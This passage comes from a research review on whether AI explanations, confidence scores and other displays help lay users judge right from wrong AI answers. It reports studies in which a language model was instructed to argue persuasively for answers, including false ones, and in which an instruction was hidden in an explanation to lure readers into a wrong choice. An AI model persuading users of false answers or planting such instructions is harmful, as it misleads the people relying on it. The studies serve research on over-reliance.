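| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |

People clearly trusted right answers more than wrong ones on easy questions, but they trusted wrong answers more on hard questions and on questions about medicine and business. Someone asking a chatbot about a mole has a medical question they can't answer themselves, which is close to the worst case in this table.

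The reversals may partly reflect how the researchers wrote the explanations. The paper describes the explanations of right and wrong answers as using the same template, but elsewhere it defines the comparison explanation as having no special framing. If the right answers did have plainer explanations, some of the extra trust in wrong answers came from better writing. That would still be a problem, because users would have been responding to the style of the explanation instead of the truth of the answer.

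Citations and statistics raised trust most consistently. A neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy, so the most persuasive explanations resembled ordinary expert writing. These features can also appear in explanations of correct answers, so users can't simply learn to distrust them.

Participants who were not at all familiar with AI gave wrong answers an average trust rating of 4.72, compared with 4.21 from self-described experts. This is weak evidence that inexperienced users are easier to mislead, because the comparison rests on very few people. Each participant judged 40 answers, so the unfamiliar group's 39 ratings probably came from one person and the experts' 191 from about five. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are too small. Most participants described themselves as slightly, moderately or very familiar with AI, and each of these groups trusted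 wrong answers significantly less than right ones.

Other differences between users are based on more data. People with little formal education or some college trusted wrong answers 0.19 points less than right ones, while people with a bachelor's degree trusted them 0.56 points less. The youngest participants, aged 18 to 24, trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less, which was not statistically significant.

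Fan and colleagues also count people who already trusted AI strongly among the most vulnerable. These people gave wrong answers a fairly high average rating of 4.61 because their trust was high to begin with. But they gave right answers 5.78, so they distinguished between the two better than other groups did.

Although three quarters of the system's answers were wrong, participants' average trust in the system as a whole fell only slightly, from 4.9 at the start of the session to about 4.5 near the end. Persuasive explanations can therefore hide a system's low overall reliability as well as its individual mistakes, at least from people who don't find out the right answers.

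### Evidence beside the answer

Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment had to leave the page to check a source. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence next to the answer. They asked 208 people without fact-checking expertise to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy that went into building it. The system predicted whether each claim was true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. It ran on Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model that newer ones have since overtaken.

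Participants could open two documents that the system had based its verdict on. For the windmill claim, one explained that a turbine on a good site could take three years or less to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents. A third group saw only the verdict and the percentage. This is how often each group used the predictions:

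| | Verdict and percentage only | With reasons for the verdict | With reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| AI was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

All three groups used correct predictions about twice as often as wrong ones. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the explanations did not measurably help or harm people's choices.

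In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the system was right on half of the claims, but about 67% of the predictions that people chose to use were right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Theta was also right half the time, but the comparable figure was at most 52%. Their task was harder, though, because they chose questions that most people get wrong and made participants pick an answer. Warren and colleagues' participants could ask for more research instead of committing to an answer.

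Easy access to the evidence probably helped too. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants also named the evidence more often than any other information as a basis for their decisions. But every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without them.

Some participants read the AI's explanations instead of opening every document. Without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw reasons for the AI's verdict and 55% of those who saw reasons for its certainty. Over-reliance didn't increase significantly in this experiment, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised particular parts of the evidence. Some participants wrote that they could spot errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations.

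The certainty percentage affected people whether or not the system was right. They used 62.6% of predictions with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. Paying attention to such a number would normally make sense, but Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that the system was right equally often at high and low certainty, and participants had no way of knowing that.

Statistics in the evidence may have had a similar effect. Although the researchers had removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable, some still tried to work out which to believe, and took numbers as a sign of a respectable source. Fan and colleagues' results show that a language model can easily supply such numbers for a wrong answer.

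People who reported less trust in the system tended to use the evidence more and the explanations less, although both correlations were weak. Reading the documents may have revealed errors that lowered their trust, or they may have opened the documents because they were already suspicious. At least one participant described the second: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

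## Why lay users misread explanations

In many of these experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's answers without making them better at telling which answers were right. Researchers have proposed four causes: people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, think they understand the system better than they do, avoid the effort of checking, or lack the knowledge to judge what they read. These causes can act together, but they call for different remedies. For example, making an explanation quicker to check helps users who want to save effort, but not those who don't know what a melanoma looks like.

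### Explanations as a sign of competence

People who give a reason for a request usually have a decent one, so listeners can save time by noticing that a reason was given without evaluating it. If users treat AI explanations the same way, even an empty explanation should raise their trust.

This idea goes back to an experiment at a library photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had an experimenter approach 120 people who were about to make copies and ask to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. This is how often people agreed:

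| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but had no effect on large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond out of habit until a request requires some effort, and then start considering the reason.

Writers who cite the study often mention only the small favours. Even that result is uncertain, according to *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. Each group in the top row had only 15 or 16 people, so the 33-point effect of the empty reason has a standard error of 14 points. The post also discusses *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication by Folkes. Two of its experiments, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the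 original result, though the conditions and wording were not exactly the same. Langer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

It is also unclear which row of the table applies to AI. The person with the mole has a lot at stake, which might seem to make their case more like a large favour. But saying yes took effort at the copier, whereas accepting an app's score is usually the easy response, however serious the consequences.

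In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a nutrition app to choose meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch anyway. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

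Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Nine agreed after empty explanations, and all ten did after real ones. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

With ten people per group, these numbers are only suggestive. Even if empty explanations had no effect on the choice of salad, a split at least as uneven as zero to four would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The empty explanations also had some content. One was a promise that the user would get the best result by following the recommendation, and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

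Other experiments suggest that the content of an explanation matters. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), 60 students reviewed 40 pictures that a simulated system had labelled as cats or dogs. Some students also saw highlights on the animal's ears, eyes and other telling features, while others saw them on the background or on nondescript patches of fur. The students then estimated how accurate the system was.

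Students who saw the senseless highlights gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy than those who saw no explanation, although the system made the same number of mistakes for both groups. Sensible highlights did not raise the estimates. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none.

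The evidence that people respond to the mere presence of an explanation is therefore weak. The display that raised trust in Correll and colleagues' discriminatory bar-exam model contained true and relevant-looking facts, so people may have been responding to those instead. Almost anyone can see that a patch of grass is a poor reason to call an animal a dog, and people may rely on the presence of an explanation mainly when they can't judge its content.

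### The illusion of understanding

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work, which Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their study, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question about the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower than at the start. They were more overconfident about mechanisms than about facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

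One likely source of the illusion is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker, and who wants instructions rather than an account of radio waves. Another is that people can name a system's main parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts interact.

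An explanation of an AI output could easily encourage that second mistake. It names the facts that mattered in one case, and users may conclude that they know how the model treats those facts in every case. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* with 40 participants supervised over video and 107 unsupervised online. Most had no practical knowledge of AI.

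Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The explanations shaded each cell red if the fact in it had raised the estimate and blue if it had lowered it. In one case, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%.

Participants explored the table, described in writing how the model worked, and took an eight-question test on what it would predict. They then saw their results. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7:

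| | Predictions only | With explanations | After writing | After the test | After the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 4.33 | 4.75 | 4.61 | 4.63 | 3.64 |
| Supervised | – | 4.60 | 3.95 | 4.10 | 3.73 |

The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the model better. But on average they answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. After they saw their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before any explanation.

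This is good evidence that people overrated their understanding, but weaker evidence about the effects of explanations. All participants saw explanations before the test, so the explanations may have improved their real understanding as well as their confidence. The online participants lowered their ratings significantly only after learning how badly they had done, which is a reasonable response to a poor result. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, trying to write an explanation was enough to lower the ratings, but among Chromik and colleagues' participants, this happened only in the supervised group, who spent longer on the task.

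The study also measured felt understanding, not trust. The two may be connected, since Hunsicker and colleagues' participants, when given explanations, felt they understood the hiring system better and stayed closer to its wrong scores. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests the illusion could grow when people mistake a shallow explanation from a source such as an AI system for a deep one. That would be a particular risk with chatbots, which can produce a fluent account of almost anything, but it is still only a prediction.

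### The effort of checking

Many accounts treat over-reliance as a bias. In these accounts, an explanation raises trust simply by being there, or fixes people's attention on the AI's answer, and most people won't think hard unless the interface forces them to. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer the main alternative in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, perhaps unconsciously, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth the effort.

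Suppose an AI system recommends a way out of a maze and is wrong 20% of the time, and each wrong answer costs the user $1. Accepting every answer without checking therefore costs an average of 20 cents. If the maze is easy, solving it might take 10 cents' worth of effort, and tracing a path that the AI has highlighted might take the same. Both are less than 20 cents, so people should check the answer whether or not they see the path, and the explanation makes no difference.

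If the maze is hard, solving it might take 60 cents' worth of effort, while tracing the highlighted path still takes 10. People should therefore check the answer if they have the path and accept it blindly if they don't. If the cost of a wrong answer rose to $4, blind acceptance would cost 80 cents on average, and even people without the path should solve the maze themselves.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with mazes and a simulated AI, with 731 participants. Explanations did not change how much people over-relied on the AI in easy mazes, but they reduced over-reliance in harder ones. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last experiment, participants valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand or the mazes were harder.

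This is the strongest experimental support for any of the four causes, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and over-reliance changed as they predicted. A fixed bias should not weaken when the pay goes up. But bias and effort are not entirely separate, because assuming that an answer with reasons is probably right is a rule of thumb, and people use rules of thumb to save effort.

The account may also explain why earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. To check it, they had to estimate every ingredient and add up the results, which was no easier than judging the whole meal.

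*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent evidence that people often don't read explanations closely. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first on their own and then again after seeing the AI's suggestion. The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, asking readers to choose the plainly wrong option. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction.

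Participants had little reason to read that explanation, because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI had agreed with them. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Reading explanations only when they disagree with the AI saves people time, but they will miss the mistakes they share with it. For example, a person who already believes their mole is harmless has the least reason to examine the explanation of a low score.

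However, spending more time on an explanation did not necessarily help. People took about four times as long to give their final answer when the AI's suggestion came with a written explanation as when it had none. Yet with written explanations, participants with no AI experience switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3% of disagreements) as when it was right (76.7%).

### Missing knowledge

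Making an explanation quicker to check doesn't help people who don't know what to look for, such as Hullman and colleagues' uninformed users.

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) compared how laypeople and experts respond to the same explanations, using 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. In one task, participants had to tell male monarch butterflies from female ones. The researchers taught the students the difference (males have black spots on their hindwings and thinner veins) but not the doctors, so the students were the experts. In another task, the images were chest X-rays showing either pneumonia or air around the lung, so the doctors were the experts and the students were the laypeople.

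Each image came with a highlighted region and a faithfulness score. The region was either where an expert would look or somewhere irrelevant. The score was close to either 0 or 1, and the researchers had explained that it measured how well the explanation matched the model's behaviour. Participants then rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The models were fictional, and participants read that all were 97% accurate.

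The table gives the average increase in these ratings when one feature of the explanation improved and the other stayed the same. An asterisk marks the results that Han and colleagues count as statistically significant:

| | Butterflies, lay | Butterflies, expert | X-rays, lay | X-rays, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better region, high score | −0.10 | 1.50* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
| Better region, low score | 0.25 | 1.05* | 0.00 | 1.11* |
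| Higher score, sensible region | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Higher score, irrelevant region | 0.80* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Experts clearly based their trust on whether the region agreed with what they knew. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople based theirs on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Only one of the four relevant lay results, from the butterflies, was significant. On the X-rays, the score barely affected lay ratings, and when the region was sensible, it affected doctors' ratings more than lay ratings (0.82 against 0.32).

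Even the one significant result, which is for lay users, depends on which threshold is used. The paper's stated threshold is 0.0001, but the correction it describes (0.05 divided by 36 tests) gives 0.0014. The result has a *p*-value of about 0.0008, so it is significant only under the second threshold.

The researchers had given the laypeople a score and taught them to read it, so their tendency to follow it also doesn't mean that they could recognise a faithful explanation on their own. One student wrote that they used the score for the lungs because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". An ordinary heat map comes with no such score, so a layperson would have only the highlighting, which this student couldn't judge.

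The study does support the claim that people without knowledge of a task can't use the content of an explanation. Lay ratings barely changed when the highlight moved from an irrelevant region to the right one. Fan and colleagues' results with chatbots fit this, since people trusted right answers more than wrong ones on easy questions but not on hard ones.

### Whether expertise solves the problem

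The doctors could use the highlighted regions, but their medical knowledge made them prone to a different mistake. They judged whether the highlight made medical sense, and were much more willing to recommend a model when the highlight fell on the right part of the lung, even if a score close to 0 indicated that it did not reflect how the model worked.

Training in AI doesn't reliably prevent people from misreading explanations either. In the experiment with three robots that crossed a field of boulders, Ehsan and colleagues compared 96 students on an AI course with 53 online workers who reported no knowledge of AI. One robot displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its learned estimates of how good each possible move was. The numbers didn't show why one move was better than another.

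The AI students found this robot harder to understand than the one that simply announced its moves, yet they ranked it as more intelligent. Many assumed that the numbers came from a sound method and would be useful for finding faults, even when they couldn't interpret them. The people without AI training preferred the announcing robot in every respect except intelligence. Some took their confusion as evidence that the robot showing numbers was intelligent, including one who wrote that "because I could not understand" the numbers, "I deemed it to be intelligent".

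The students were therefore somewhat more impressed by the numbers than the untrained group was. Their training may not be the only reason, because the groups also differed in other ways, such as where the researchers recruited them. Participants only ranked the robots, so the study doesn't show whether either group would have relied too much on them.

Professionals make similar mistakes. Chromik and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers used tools that display explanations as charts. The participants tended to take the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model.

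In Spillner and colleagues' newer data, experience with AI didn't consistently help people tell good advice from bad. When experienced participants disagreed with the AI and saw a written explanation, they switched to its answer 51.1% of the time if it was right and 36.9% if it was wrong. That gap of 14.2 points compares with 3.4 points among people without experience. But with bar charts, which presented the same kind of information, experienced participants switched more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%). Experience seems to have made people more sceptical of written explanations, though the researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance.

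Most of the tendencies described here are common to everyone. The people who trusted the nutrition app after receiving empty explanations all had a background in IT, and studies have found the illusion of explanatory depth in expert adults as well as novices. Experts also skip checks that seem unnecessary.

Lay users differ from experts mainly in what they can do once they become suspicious. An engineer who doubts a heat map can alter the photograph and see whether the score changes, and a dermatologist can examine the mole. A person at home can't tell from the red edge whether the score is right. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' terms, the easiest way for them to check it may be a medical appointment, but they were using the app to decide whether they needed one.

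## Other ways to show lay users how reliable a model is

A developer can show users how reliable a model is without explaining its outputs. The skin app could display how often it is right, mark its least certain scores, or describe the photographs it handles badly. It could also show reasons its answer might be wrong, or prompt users for their own opinion before showing them a score.

Most of these methods can reduce over-reliance, but so can anything that makes people use the model less. Ideally, a method makes people accept fewer wrong outputs without making them accept fewer right ones. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, links to sources lowered agreement with wrong answers and raised agreement with right ones.

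### Stated accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some learned nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of an earlier set of cases. Each figure was true of a real model, but all the models made the same predictions for these 40 dates.

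Participants who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate tended to follow it more often than those who read a lower figure or none. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction after disagreeing with it. Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 dates, and from then on the stated accuracy accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

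The figure did not help participants tell right predictions from wrong ones, so it probably made them accept more of both. It was also a poor guide to how well a model would do on the cases they saw, since models that had been right on 60% and 95% of earlier cases did equally well on these. Similarly, an app's laboratory accuracy may not carry over to photographs taken in a bathroom.

An overall accuracy figure is more useful for choosing between models. In the earlier example of two models that were right 90% and 70% of the time, a user gained 0.25 per decision from knowing which was which. People may find it hard to guess how accurate a model is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, participants expected their AI adviser to judge about three out of five transcripts correctly, whether its quality was low, medium or high.

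Even when people know how often a good model is right, they may not make full use of it. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), some participants knew that their model was right 90% of the time, but only 65% of their own answers were right. They would have done much better by accepting every output.

### Observed accuracy

People can also learn about a model by watching it succeed and fail. In another of Yin and colleagues' experiments, with 1,042 people, the model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates. All participants then saw the same predictions for the other 20, and they followed the model more often if it had done better in the first half.

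Participants seem to have compared the model with themselves more than with its advertised accuracy. In the first experiment, only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model by the halfway point. After participants saw the scores, agreement with the model rose in every group, even among people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%.

Watching a model may not help, however, if people never find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions, mostly about science, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.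 This is how often the model persuaded people:

| | Model with a record of right answers | Model with a record of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback learned to discount the model that had been wrong, but the model's record made no significant difference for people who got none. The questions were hard, so participants had little chance of spotting the errors themselves. A separate group of students averaged 47% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%.

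A good record also made false claims persuasive. In the first experiment, 24 people talked to a model that was right in four conversations and then argued for a false answer in the fifth. Their confidence moved an average of 46 points towards the false answer. The average move towards the model's answer was 45 points among everyone whose model had that record, including those who heard a true claim in the fifth conversation. A track record therefore has the same weakness as a stated accuracy, because it affects trust in right and wrong outputs alike.

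The person with the mole does not quickly learn whether the model was right. According to *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), people in this position judge a model partly by whether it agrees with them when they are confident in their own answers.

An app could let new users practise on photographs with known diagnoses, but they would learn little about the model's reliability from a few cases. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting all of five cases right, and one that is right 70% of the time still has a 17% chance.

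### Confidence in each output

Unlike overall accuracy, a separate figure for each output can be high when the output is right and low when it is wrong. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that displaying a model's confidence helped people adjust their trust from case to case but did not make their decisions more accurate. Explanations did neither, although that test had only nine new participants.

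One possible reason is that a warning doesn't supply a better answer, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. If a model has a 60% chance of being right about a question with two possible answers, a user who would be right 55% of the time alone should still follow the model's answer.

Even an ideal confidence score can lead users to reject right outputs. Suppose a model accurately displays 95% confidence for 100 outputs and 65% for another 100. With the earlier gains and losses, where a wrong output loses four times what a right one gains, a user should follow only the more confident outputs. That avoids 35 of the 40 errors but gives up 65 right outputs. Following all 200 outputs yields 160 − 40 × 4 = 0, while following only the more confident half yields 95 − 5 × 4 = 75. A method that leads people to reject some right outputs can therefore be worth using if errors do enough harm.

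People don't always use confidence scores this way. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally influenced people more than its confidence in each prediction. The content of the output can matter too. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly dismissed an AI system's confident judgements that someone was lying. The evidence is mixed, though, because Warren and colleagues' participants clearly responded to a certainty percentage.

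The score can also fail when people most need it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 experienced trivia players with 16 AI systems in live tournaments. When players and AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence worked little better than chance. Asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87% confidence. Confidence may be a better guide elsewhere, because the question writers tried to stump both people and AI, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

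### Disclosed limitations

Ventura and colleagues' skin-cancer study tested whether people judge an AI system better if they know its weaknesses. All 418 participants learned a common rule for recognising melanomas and how to read the panel with the score, familiarity score and heat map. They then received one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the model was confident
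- two examples in which it was not
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the score, even though the mole was the same.

Each participant then saw one of five sets of 15 cases. They rated each prediction from 0 to 100 on how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. The two trust ratings were so similar that the researchers combined them.

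Examples alone made little difference, whether they showed the model at its most or least confident. People who also read the warning trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples (average ratings of 73 and 67) and estimated the model's accuracy about 6 points higher. The warning may not have caused this increase, because their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the same examples without it. If it did, perhaps disclosing the app's faults made it seem more honest.

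The researchers measured calibration by comparing people's ratings with six measures of the model's performance. The group with the warning differed significantly from the group with no examples on three of the six trust comparisons and four of the six for estimated accuracy. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no significant difference once the researchers accounted for traits such as how readily people trusted AI beforehand.

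The set of cases people saw mattered more than the introductions. On average, it explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, and the introductions explained another 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were.

However, some of the effect is arithmetic. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, people whose set was 70% accurate would be perfectly calibrated and people whose set was 50% accurate would be 20 points off, even if nobody had noticed how accurate their set was. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

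Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, though they could not fit a reliable statistical model of how it changed. Participants never learned which predictions were right, so improvement would have been surprising. The study also measured ratings, not decisions, so it doesn't show whether the warning would make anyone reject more wrong scores. A warning about blur might work better if the app displayed it when someone submitted a blurred photograph.

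### Arguments for and against an answer

A language model can argue against its own answer as well as for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to very hard problems from an engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that newer ones have since surpassed.

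One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. This is how often each group accepted the answers:

| | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary | Argument for | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer was right | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Answer was wrong | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |

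People who saw arguments on both sides accepted right answers 7 points more often, and wrong answers 7 points less often, than people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that this was the only format that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the model's reasoning persuaded people without helping them do so.

Their own figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The gap between the two rates was 21 points with either the full reasoning or arguments on both sides. Summaries also moved both rates in the right direction, and only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers. Each rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so a drop of 7 points could easily be due to chance.

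Before seeing each answer, participants reported how well they knew the problem. This is how often they then judged the answer correctly:

| | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary | Argument for | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

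People who knew the answer did best with no explanation, while those who thought they might solve the problem did best with arguments on both sides. Lay users are closest to the people in the bottom row, who did slightly better with the full reasoning than with arguments on both sides. But even with the full reasoning, they were right only 58.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With the one-sided argument, which is closest to a chatbot's usual reply, they did barely better than chance.

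Participants were poor judges of what helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 57% of the time. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they did not, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (67% versus 56%). Most of the answers in those cases were wrong, so finding the reasoning unhelpful was a useful warning.

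Counterarguments may work better if they appear only when people are too trusting. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, with help from a simulated AI. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

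The researchers then showed arguments for the AI's answer when trust was low and arguments against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance, which includes over-reliance and under-reliance, by up to 38%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

An interface can also make users commit to an answer before it shows them the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied such steps, which they call cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think before accepting advice. Ventura and colleagues' summary of the evidence says that committing first reduces over-reliance and can improve how well people and AI perform together, even when explanations are available.

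Steps that slow people down can also make them reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Everyone answered before seeing advice from GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of answering first. It tested three changes to the advice. One added a reminder to verify it, another highlighted in red the words to which the model had given a low probability, and the third gave hints from which people had to work out the recommended answer.

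On the logic questions, the highlighting and the hints made people reject more wrong advice. People also followed right advice somewhat less often, but not to a statistically significant degree. With the jars, the hints made people ignore more wrong advice but, by one measure, more right advice too. Only the reminder improved people's responses to both right and wrong advice, and only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore the reminder if they see it constantly.

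Their main measure is the share of good advice that people follow divided by the share of bad advice they follow. This ratio can improve even when both shares fall by the same amount. For example, if people go from following 80% of good advice and 60% of bad advice to following 60% and 40%, the ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.5.

Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to change it. In a study by Gor and colleagues, trivia teams gave their own answer before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. When the team was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The players were experts, and some lay users may be less attached to their guesses. A lay user's guess about a mole is also of little use, so the app might do better to ask first whether the mole has changed.

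### What each method needs

A stated accuracy has to be measured on cases like the user's own, preferably by an outside assessor. Users can judge accuracy from experience only if they get prompt feedback on enough cases, which is realistic for a weather forecast but rarely for a diagnosis. A disclosed limitation helps only people who can recognise that it applies to them. Most users can see that a photograph is blurred, for example, but not that their mole is unlike those in the training data.

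Showing users arguments for and against an answer works only if the argument against it is stronger when the answer is wrong. Cross-checking and fact-checking can create this difference by bringing in outside information, and they improved some written justifications in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Srinivasan and Thomason's method also requires knowing how much each user trusts the AI at that moment. They had to ask users, because they could not predict this trust accurately from behaviour. Having users answer first mainly helps those who know something about the task.

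Confidence scores need to be accurate, so that outputs with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Otherwise, even users who apply the right threshold will follow outputs they should reject. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an experiment in which overstating a model's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. That can happen when people follow a good model too rarely, but overstating confidence would do harm where they already follow the model too often.

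Accurate confidence scores are still not enough if they hardly vary. A model that is right 80% of the time and displays 80% confidence for every output is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help users decide which outputs to reject.
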